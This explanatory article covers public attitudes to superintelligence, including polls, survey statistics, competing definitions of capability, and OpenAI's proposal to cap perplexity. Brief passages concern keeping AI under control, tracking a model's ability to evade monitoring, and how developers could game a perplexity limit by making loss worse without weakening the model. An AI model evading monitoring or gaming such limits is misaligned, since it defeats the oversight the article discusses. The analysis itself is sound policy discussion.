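# Public attitudes to superintelligence, and why the question is hard to answer

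## The question and how opinion on it is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several leading companies say they intend to build it, and since about 2017 researchers and polling firms have asked ordinary people what they think of the idea. Opposition seems to have risen sharply. In 2018, 27% of 2,000 Americans opposed developing "high-level machine intelligence", according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter in a report on American attitudes to AI. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette put a similar question to 1,000 registered US voters, and 58% opposed companies building "superintelligent AI", as Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

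The two surveys asked about different machines. The 2018 respondents read about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, the person in the middle of the range of ability. The researchers noted that many people would call this human-level AI. The 2026 respondents read about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", with science, strategy and persuasion as examples. Someone could welcome the 2018 machine and oppose the 2026 one without contradiction. The two figures therefore don't show that opposition doubled, although some of the rise may well be real, given how much AI changed in those eight years.

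### Turing and Good on machines that surpass people

The wording of such questions has been a concern since the subject began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but declined to answer the question in that form. He argued that looking for the meaning of "machine" and "think" in ordinary usage would lead to settling the matter with a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century educated people would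 talk of machines thinking and nobody would object.

Turing's remark about Gallup polls is narrower than it looks. Although a poll cannot establish whether machines think, it can establish whether people want thinking machines, because that is a question about attitudes. Turing's method of replacing a vague term with a test that somebody could run, before arguing about the answer, also applies here.

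Turing also answered the objection that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that there can be none. He called it "Heads in the Sand" and suspected that it affects most people who consider the matter, especially intellectuals, since they prize the power of thinking and tend to base human superiority on it. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate than refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. The joke is a fair reply to someone who reasons from "dreadful" to "impossible", but it does not address voters who believe engineers can build superintelligence and oppose building it because they dread the consequences.

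Turing (1951) came closer to the modern question a year later in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk he gave on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May. He went through the rational arguments for and against thinking machines, then turned to what he called the irrational ones. He thought many people were extremely opposed "simply because they do not like the idea". The reasons he suggested for this dislike are hardly irrational, though. A thinking machine might outdo its makers at thinking, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could stay in control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would still be humiliated. Turing compared this to the chance that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which people don't worry about because they have lived beside these animals for a very long time without the animals getting much cleverer. He judged the danger from machines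 to be much closer, almost certainly within the next millennium if it came at all. In another talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long.

The statistician Irving John Good was far keener. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he sketched a route to such a machine. He thought the hard part would be building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected medicine to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and efficient robots to cause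 unemployment, but he hoped the machines would suggest remedies for both. He wanted a single machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, to avoid conflict between rival ones. He thought it would be "cheap at the price" whatever it cost, and guessed it would arrive in 1978.

Three years later Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers still quote this definition, among them the neuroscientist Christof Koch in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first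 such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In a passage that Vernor Vinge reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, Good also said that one would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

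Good supported superintelligence on a condition, but he did not say who would judge whether it had been met. In his 1962 essay, he gave the United Nations a role but gave none to public consent.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Public consent became an explicit demand on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

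The campaign uses more than one definition of superintelligence. In a short paragraph of context before this demand, the institute describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Hardin defined it as outperforming all humans on "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet Hardin's definition and still fail at a third of those tasks.

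More than 800 people had signed on the day of release, as reported in The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The count on the Future of Life Institute's page for the Statement later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The early names were an odd mixture, which was rather the point:

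- the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell
- Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and the businessman Richard Branson
- Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
- the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim
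- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex

Five Nobel laureates also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Newspapers called the proposal a ban, but Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. If a ban has no end date and a pause lasts until some condition is met, the signatories are asking for a pause, though possibly a very long one.

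The second condition gives the public a veto on paper, but it does not specify how to tell when the public has lifted it. "Strong" could mean 51% or 80%, in one country or in all of them, measured by poll or by referendum. In practice, people use polls. The institute released its own poll alongside the Statement, in which 5% of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting that 5% from 100%. The 95% therefore includes people who would like superintelligence built under strict rules and people who had no view.

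Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted the polling with the views of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had recently dismissed talk of existential risk from AI. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, as the article discloses.) In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Britain. Supporters of the American bill could soon cite the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

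### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Figures like that 68% come from interviews with one or two thousand people, out of a population of hundreds of millions. Such small samples can work surprisingly well if the people are chosen at random. For a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, so each person has a known chance of selection. They can then use probability theory to calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population.

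An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Firms use these panels a great deal, and they are much cheaper and faster than random sampling, but nobody knows how likely any given citizen was to end up in the pool. The survey behind the 2018 figure had a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The pilot is a very clear case of self-selection, because its respondents chose both to join the marketplace and to take the survey.

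However they find respondents, pollsters usually correct the results by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people has 400 women and 600 men, but the population is 51% female. Each woman's answer gets a weight of 510/400, or about 1.28, and each man's gets a weight of 490/600, or about 0.82. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men oppose superintelligence, opposition is 48% before weighting and 50.2% after.

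Pollsters weight their samples by age, education, region and often past vote. They can only weight by traits that they have measured and whose share of the population they know. If people who enjoy online surveys are also fonder of technology than others of the same age, sex and education, the weights do not remove that bias.

The margin of error describes the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is

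margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. In 95% of samples the distance is less than 1.96 standard errors, which is where the multiplier comes from and what "95% confidence" refers to. The product p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so pollsters normally quote that worst case. For 2,000 people it gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points either way.

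The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample of 2,000 people is as precise for the United States as for Denmark, as long as it is a small part of the population. Because n is under a square root, a firm would need 8,000 interviews to halve the margin to 1.1 points. The margin is also wider for subgroups. Of the 2,000 people in the 2018 survey, 195 had a degree in computer science or engineering, and the margin for that group is about 7 points.

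Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults from the autumn when the Statement appeared, is a typical case. The firm reached people by text message and through a panel, weighted the answers to match the national population, and reported a margin of ±2.2 points, the same figure worked out above. It described all respondents as randomly selected. But a random draw from a panel is a random sample of the panel's members, and whether it is also a random sample of adults depends on how those members joined. Weighting also reduces precision somewhat. In the invented example above, the 1,000 weighted interviews are about as precise as 950 unweighted ones. The reported margin of ±2.2 points is therefore best read as a minimum.

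The same arithmetic applies to the two results from 2018 and 2026. Treated as simple random samples, the 27% has a margin of about 1.9 points and the 58% a margin of about 3.1. Margins of independent samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin on the difference is √(1.9² + 3.1²), or about 3.6 points. The difference is 31 points, too large for sampling chance to be a plausible explanation. The remaining explanations are that Americans changed their minds, that the population surveyed changed from adults to registered voters, and that the surveys asked different questions about different machines. The margins of error cannot show how much each contributed.

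## What "more capable than humans" can mean

The 2018 and 2026 surveys described different machines, but both described them by comparison with people. Such a comparison is easy for a single task. A calculator, for example, is clearly better than a person at multiplication. The comparison is harder when it covers "nearly everything", because capability is then a list of scores, one for each task, and there is more than one way to combine them into an overall judgment.

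A machine that does at least as well as a person at every task on a list, and better at one or more, is more capable on that list no matter how much each task counts. Economists call this dominance. If the machine does better at some tasks and worse at others, which of the two is more capable depends on how much each task counts.

### Scores and weights

Take an invented example with three tasks, each scored out of 100.

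| | Mathematics | Running a long project | Reading people | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine | 95 | 30 | 60 | 61.7 | 42.5 |

With equal weights, the machine's total is (95 + 30 + 60)/3, or 61.7, ahead of the human's 50. If mathematics counts for 0.1 of the total, projects for 0.7 and reading people for 0.2, the machine gets 0.1 × 95 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42.5. The human is now ahead, although only the weights have changed.

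Neither set of weights is a mistake. A research institute might give mathematics a weight of a third or more, while a building contractor would give it almost none. If the weight for reading people stays at 0.2, the machine scores higher once mathematics counts for more than about 0.22, so two people who disagree only slightly about the value of mathematics can reach opposite conclusions.

Even if people agreed on the weights, the result would still depend on the tests. Suppose the examiners switch to a different mathematics test, on which the human still scores 50 but the machine scores only 55. The order on every task is the same as before, but the machine's equal-weight average falls to 48.3, below the human's. A test usually shows which of two systems is better at something, but it is much less reliable as a measure of how much better, and an average depends on the size of the difference.

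Real tests can also have a ceiling. AI developers used to report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. Scores rose little after 2023 because they were near that limit, not because AI had nearly stopped improving.

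Whether an AI system is more capable than humans also depends on the conditions of the comparison. A chess player is weaker with three minutes on the clock than with three hours. For an AI system, the conditions include how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. The human's conditions also have to be specified, since a mathematician can do more with an AI model's help than with only a pencil. If people may use AI, the machine alone surpasses them only when adding a human partner no longer improves the results.

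### Which humans

"Humans" is also imprecise. The comparison could be with the median person, an expert in the task, the best person in the world at it, or all of humanity working together. These standards can be very different. Most people cannot prove anything about prime numbers, so a machine could beat the median person at number theory and still be useless to a number theorist.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, is usually defined by comparison with the median human, or something close to that. Gizmodo says AGI is generally understood to mean a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the typical human brain, but notes that the industry still has no widely agreed definition.

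The best human is a different person for each task. Suppose three specialists each score 90 in their own field and 45 in the other two, for an average of 60. A machine that scores 80 in all three fields has a higher average than any of them, but it scores lower than the specialist in each field. The three specialists would also outperform it as a group if each worked in their own field.

Humanity as a whole is the most demanding comparison, because people solve hard problems by dividing the work, arguing, and building on what earlier generations wrote down. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to far surpass any one man, however clever. On a strict reading, a machine could meet that definition and still be less capable than ten thousand clever people working together.

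### Four attempts at a definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the verbal definition that most later writers borrow. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition refers only to "humans" and no longer specifies the best human brains.

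The phrases "virtually all" and "of interest" in Bostrom's definition leave the weighting of domains open, so somebody has to decide which domains are of interest and how many of them a machine may fail. This did little harm in a book about what might follow once such a machine exists, because Bostrom was imagining one so far ahead of humans that the exceptions would hardly matter. It is a bigger problem for anyone who has to say whether a particular system qualifies.

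Bostrom also distinguished three kinds of superintelligence: a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, a large collection of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now, and a mind about as fast as a human one but vastly smarter. A hundred thousand copies of a competent engineer, working day and night, might qualify as the collective kind even if no copy understands anything a human engineer does not. People who say they fear or want superintelligence could have any of these in mind.

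Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to replace such judgements with mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

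The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated economy.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run, with total rewards capped at 1.
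- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This is the same weighted total as in the table, but with infinitely many tasks instead of three. Each task has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, and simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

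The formula still involves a choice, because the length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measured length on a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that somebody has to pick. Switching to another such computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a programmer can write an interpreter that runs one computer's programs on the other. Even a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, because K is in an exponent, although theorists often treat a fixed number of bits as harmless.

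Suppose, for example, that mathematics and running a project are the only environments. The human earns a reward of 0.5 in each, while the AI earns 0.95 in mathematics and 0.30 on the project. On one reference machine, the shortest program is 3 bits long for mathematics and 5 bits for the project, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The AI's universal intelligence is then 0.95/8 + 0.30/32 ≈ 0.128, against 0.078 for the human. On another reference machine, the lengths are swapped, and the AI scores 0.95/32 + 0.30/8 ≈ 0.067, which is below the human's unchanged score of 0.078.

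Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, however unintelligent, there is a reference machine on which its score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. A realistic hospital or parliament would take a very long program to simulate, so it would count for almost nothing compared with a simple puzzle. Legg and Hutter's formula is a serious attempt to define intelligence in general, but it does not specify which human a machine must beat, and nobody can use it to decide whether a machine has done so.

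*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is much more practical. It grades AI systems by the share of skilled adults they can match. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing English is people who are literate and fluent in it. The paper grades narrow systems separately from general ones. It rated the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging" general one, roughly equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

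Those grades are now out of date, but the scheme is still one of the clearest about which humans machines are compared with. It is less clear about which tasks count. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to a future benchmark. If a score of 50 marks the median skilled adult, the machine in the table passes on two of the three tasks and counts as competent, however badly it runs a project.

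*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists the abilities an AI would need to match a well-educated adult. The tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results, and ten broad abilities each count for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which would be a serious problem in a human employee. The paper warns that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

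Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the most usable of the four, and anyone who dislikes the equal weights can change them and recalculate. But the scale stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot measure how far a system has gone beyond that. For superintelligence, they reused Bostrom's wording.

### Ahead in mathematics, behind elsewhere

AI in late 2026 is a good test for these definitions because its abilities are so uneven. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The proof, which *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) called an "AI-written solution", threw the mathematical world into disarray. On this problem, the choice of definition makes no difference, because AI did better than the median person,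 the expert, the best living mathematician and everyone who had worked on it before.

AI is much weaker at controlling a body. Most people can cross a cluttered room and pick up a cup without thinking about it, while general-purpose language models are far less reliable at steering a robot. Whether this counts against them depends on which tasks are on the list. Morris and colleagues considered only non-physical tasks, so they could leave this weakness out. But working out where to put a foot or a hand is arguably mental work too, and someone who wants a robot to look after an elderly parent would give physical skill a lot of weight.

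"Is AI more capable than humans?" had no single answer in late 2026, although narrower questions did. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), a daily question to Americans that November, concerned problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" solve. It specifies both the field and the standard of comparison. Success is also unusually easy to recognise, because mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can check a proof line by line.

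The word "can't" is still ambiguous. It might mean that the best mathematicians have tried to solve a problem and failed, or that they never could solve it. The Riemann hypothesis settles the matter on the first reading, but nothing could settle it on the second, since somebody might have found a proof in 2090. Most people would surely take the first reading, and the facts can then show that a respondent who answered "no" was wrong. Facts of this kind can establish what the machine is, so that people who disagree about wanting it are at least disagreeing about the same thing, though they cannot show whether somebody is right to want it.

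### Perplexity as a yardstick

Measuring capability became a practical matter in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed limiting it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

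They did suggest a unit, perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, eight days earlier. Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually came:

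perplexity = exp(−(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N)/N)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for somebody guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often leave out the final exponential and report log-perplexity, for which lower is also better. They also call this cross-entropy loss or, when they measure it after the first stage of training, pretraining loss.

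*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that prediction is equivalent to compression, and that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. The argument has some merit, because following a proof helps in predicting its last line, although it seems odd to equate intelligence with guessing the next word. If Pachocki is right, a single quantity underlies performance on all the tasks, and there may be less need to argue about how to weight them.

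OpenAI's own figures give the idea some support. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics begin to emerge in that last range. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to these figures. On that trend, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

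Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about one half, but wrote that he didn't know what they would be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Perplexity has no built-in human reference point for measuring how far AI exceeds people. One could be set by asking people to predict the next token, but people are bad at this task. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse than even quite small models of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed humans years before it could prove a new theorem or manage a long project. A perplexity value also doesn't show which capabilities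 a model has. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and receive rewards for doing them well.

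Figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, show how large this omission is. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 22 points apart, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The difference in usefulness was considerable, as anyone who used both will know.

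In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. The estimate covers models whose weights anyone can download and measures capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov was not at all sure that it does, since companies facing a cap would put more effort into other improvements.

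The other drawbacks Kaplan raised concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网, he argued that a developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. Two days earlier, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made a similar point about gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would give a very low probability to any text containing the word "zebra", which would worsen its perplexity. They still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than none, as one part of a larger scheme.

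Companies' perplexity scores can also differ without anyone cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the other splits the word in two, its average is 0.69 per token, even though its prediction is equally good. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but not those caused by differences in training data.

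*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the standard type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but is wrong. The paper also shows that lower perplexity does not always go with higher accuracy, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.3 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong but has a perplexity of only 1.18.

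Perplexity therefore seems useful for following progress within one company's series of models, but poorly suited to comparing a model with a person. Kaplan also wanted to track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is sensible, but overall capability has to come from an index of many tests, as the scores of 127 and 149 did, so somebody again has to choose the tests and decide how to weight them.

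### Vague words and clear judgements

Some readers may object that people can oppose superintelligence without a precise definition of it, just as they oppose dangerous driving without one. British law doesn't define dangerous driving precisely either. Juries convict people under the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which driving is dangerous if it falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

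The vagueness of "more capable than humans" doesn't matter in clear cases. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that a vague statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its terms precise. A machine that beats everyone at everything is more capable than humans however we measure performance and weight the tasks. Limiting the claim to "nearly all" tasks makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose a human scores 50 on every task, while a machine scores 100 on nearly all of them and zero on the rest. The human comes out ahead only if the exceptions carry more than half of the total weight. That could happen if the machine lacked something most other work depends on, such as memory, but such a machine would be a strange sort of superintelligence. Someone who opposes building a machine that clearly surpasses humans therefore has a definite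 opinion.

The comparison with dangerous driving makes the question look better than it is. Hardly anyone is in favour of dangerous driving, because the word "dangerous" already expresses disapproval. "More capable" doesn't, so fast driving is a closer parallel. Many people dislike fast driving, but what they would forbid depends on whether the car is doing 40 miles an hour past a school or 70 on a motorway. Jurors also know what driving is like, whereas nobody has encountered a superintelligence.

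Most of the difficulty therefore lies with machines in between. Someone might welcome AI that matches a good doctor but dread AI that outthinks all of humanity. If a pollster asks them about AI "smarter than humans", their answer depends on what the phrase means, so Fine's test gives no result. They have to pick a meaning, and another person with identical views may pick a different one. How much this matters in practice depends on the definitions pollsters supply and how much respondents' answers change with them.

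Specialists have no agreed unit for setting a limit on AI capability. GPT-4.5 and o3, for example, rank in one order by loss and in the opposite order by an index of capability. This makes it harder for the public to decide only whether there should be a limit and let specialists decide where, as happens with speed limits. Few drivers could explain why a particular road has a limit of 50, but the engineers who set it agree on how to measure speed. Altman and Brockman also don't leave the level to specialists. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is hard without an agreed way to measure the difference.

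## Whether people want such machines built

Without an agreed measure of capability, pollsters write their own description of a machine and ask people whether anyone should build it. In 2018, Americans were almost evenly split over building a machine that outperforms the median person at most paid work. In 2025 and 2026, majorities opposed building a much stronger one under present conditions. But in the survey that offered the option, fewer than a third said nobody should ever build it.

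### A near tie in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Respondents read the definition of high-level machine intelligence that uses the median human as its standard. One of its example tasks was asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They then rated how much they supported or opposed developing them on a five-point scale, with "I don't know" as a sixth choice.

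In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, 8% of respondents strongly supported development and 24% moderately supported it, while 16% were moderately opposed and 11% strongly opposed. Another 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% didn't know. Added before rounding, support came to 31% and opposition to 27%. The margin of error on this four-point lead is about 3.3 points even without allowing for weighting, so the result was close to a tie. The 41% who took neither side were a larger group than either the supporters or the opponents.

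In 2018, the same people already supported AI in general more than this more capable machine, with 41% in favour of developing AI and 22% opposed. Before asking about AI in general, Zhang and Dafoe had shown them everyday uses such as translation, spam filters and computer games. But the two answers had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that either answer perfectly predicts the other, so many respondents may have been expressing a general feeling about AI more than a view of this particular machine.

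In the same survey, 34% of respondents expected the machines to be bad for humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Only 27% opposed development, so at least 7% expected harm but did not oppose development.

### Taking the 64% apart

The Future of Life Institute's poll is the most detailed of the direct surveys. Bryson Gillette ran it between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and described two machines to each of 2,000 adults.

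The survey defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that can work towards complicated goals and match skilled human experts at many different kinds of task. Examples included running a research project without guidance, diagnosing illnesses and carrying out a business plan over several years. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing new technologies, designing better AI systems, and planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war. Respondents also read which companies were trying to build each kind of AI, and that there was controversy about whether they should.

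The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% feel nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is safe and controllable, or ever. This figure is accurate, but it combines two different answers. Bryson Gillette reported that 30% thought the technology should never be developed, which leaves 34% who would accept it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

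Both groups oppose building superhuman AI now, since nobody has yet shown that it would be safe. It is therefore reasonable to count all 64% as opposed to companies carrying on as they are. But the 34% who say "not until" could belong on either side of the question of whether Americans want superintelligence at all. Some may be enthusiasts who want proof of safety first, as Good did in 1965 when he welcomed an ultraintelligent machine provided that it was docile. Others may think that no proof of safety will ever be good enough, and so oppose ever building it. Settled opposition could therefore be anywhere between 30% and 64%.

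Applying Tegmark's subtraction to the same data would support a very different headline: 70% of Americans don't want to rule out superhuman AI for good. That figure would be about as informative as his 95%, because it includes people with no view and people who would accept such AI only after a proof that may never come.

Only 16% were what Bryson Gillette called "bought in", which means that they would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The institute put the share in favour of "as quickly as possible" at 5%, so about 11% must have chosen normal business. Bryson Gillette classified a further 16% as "ambiguous", and about 4% fell outside all of these groups. (A separate question about an immediate pause on advanced AI also happened to get 64% support, and the two results are easy to confuse.)

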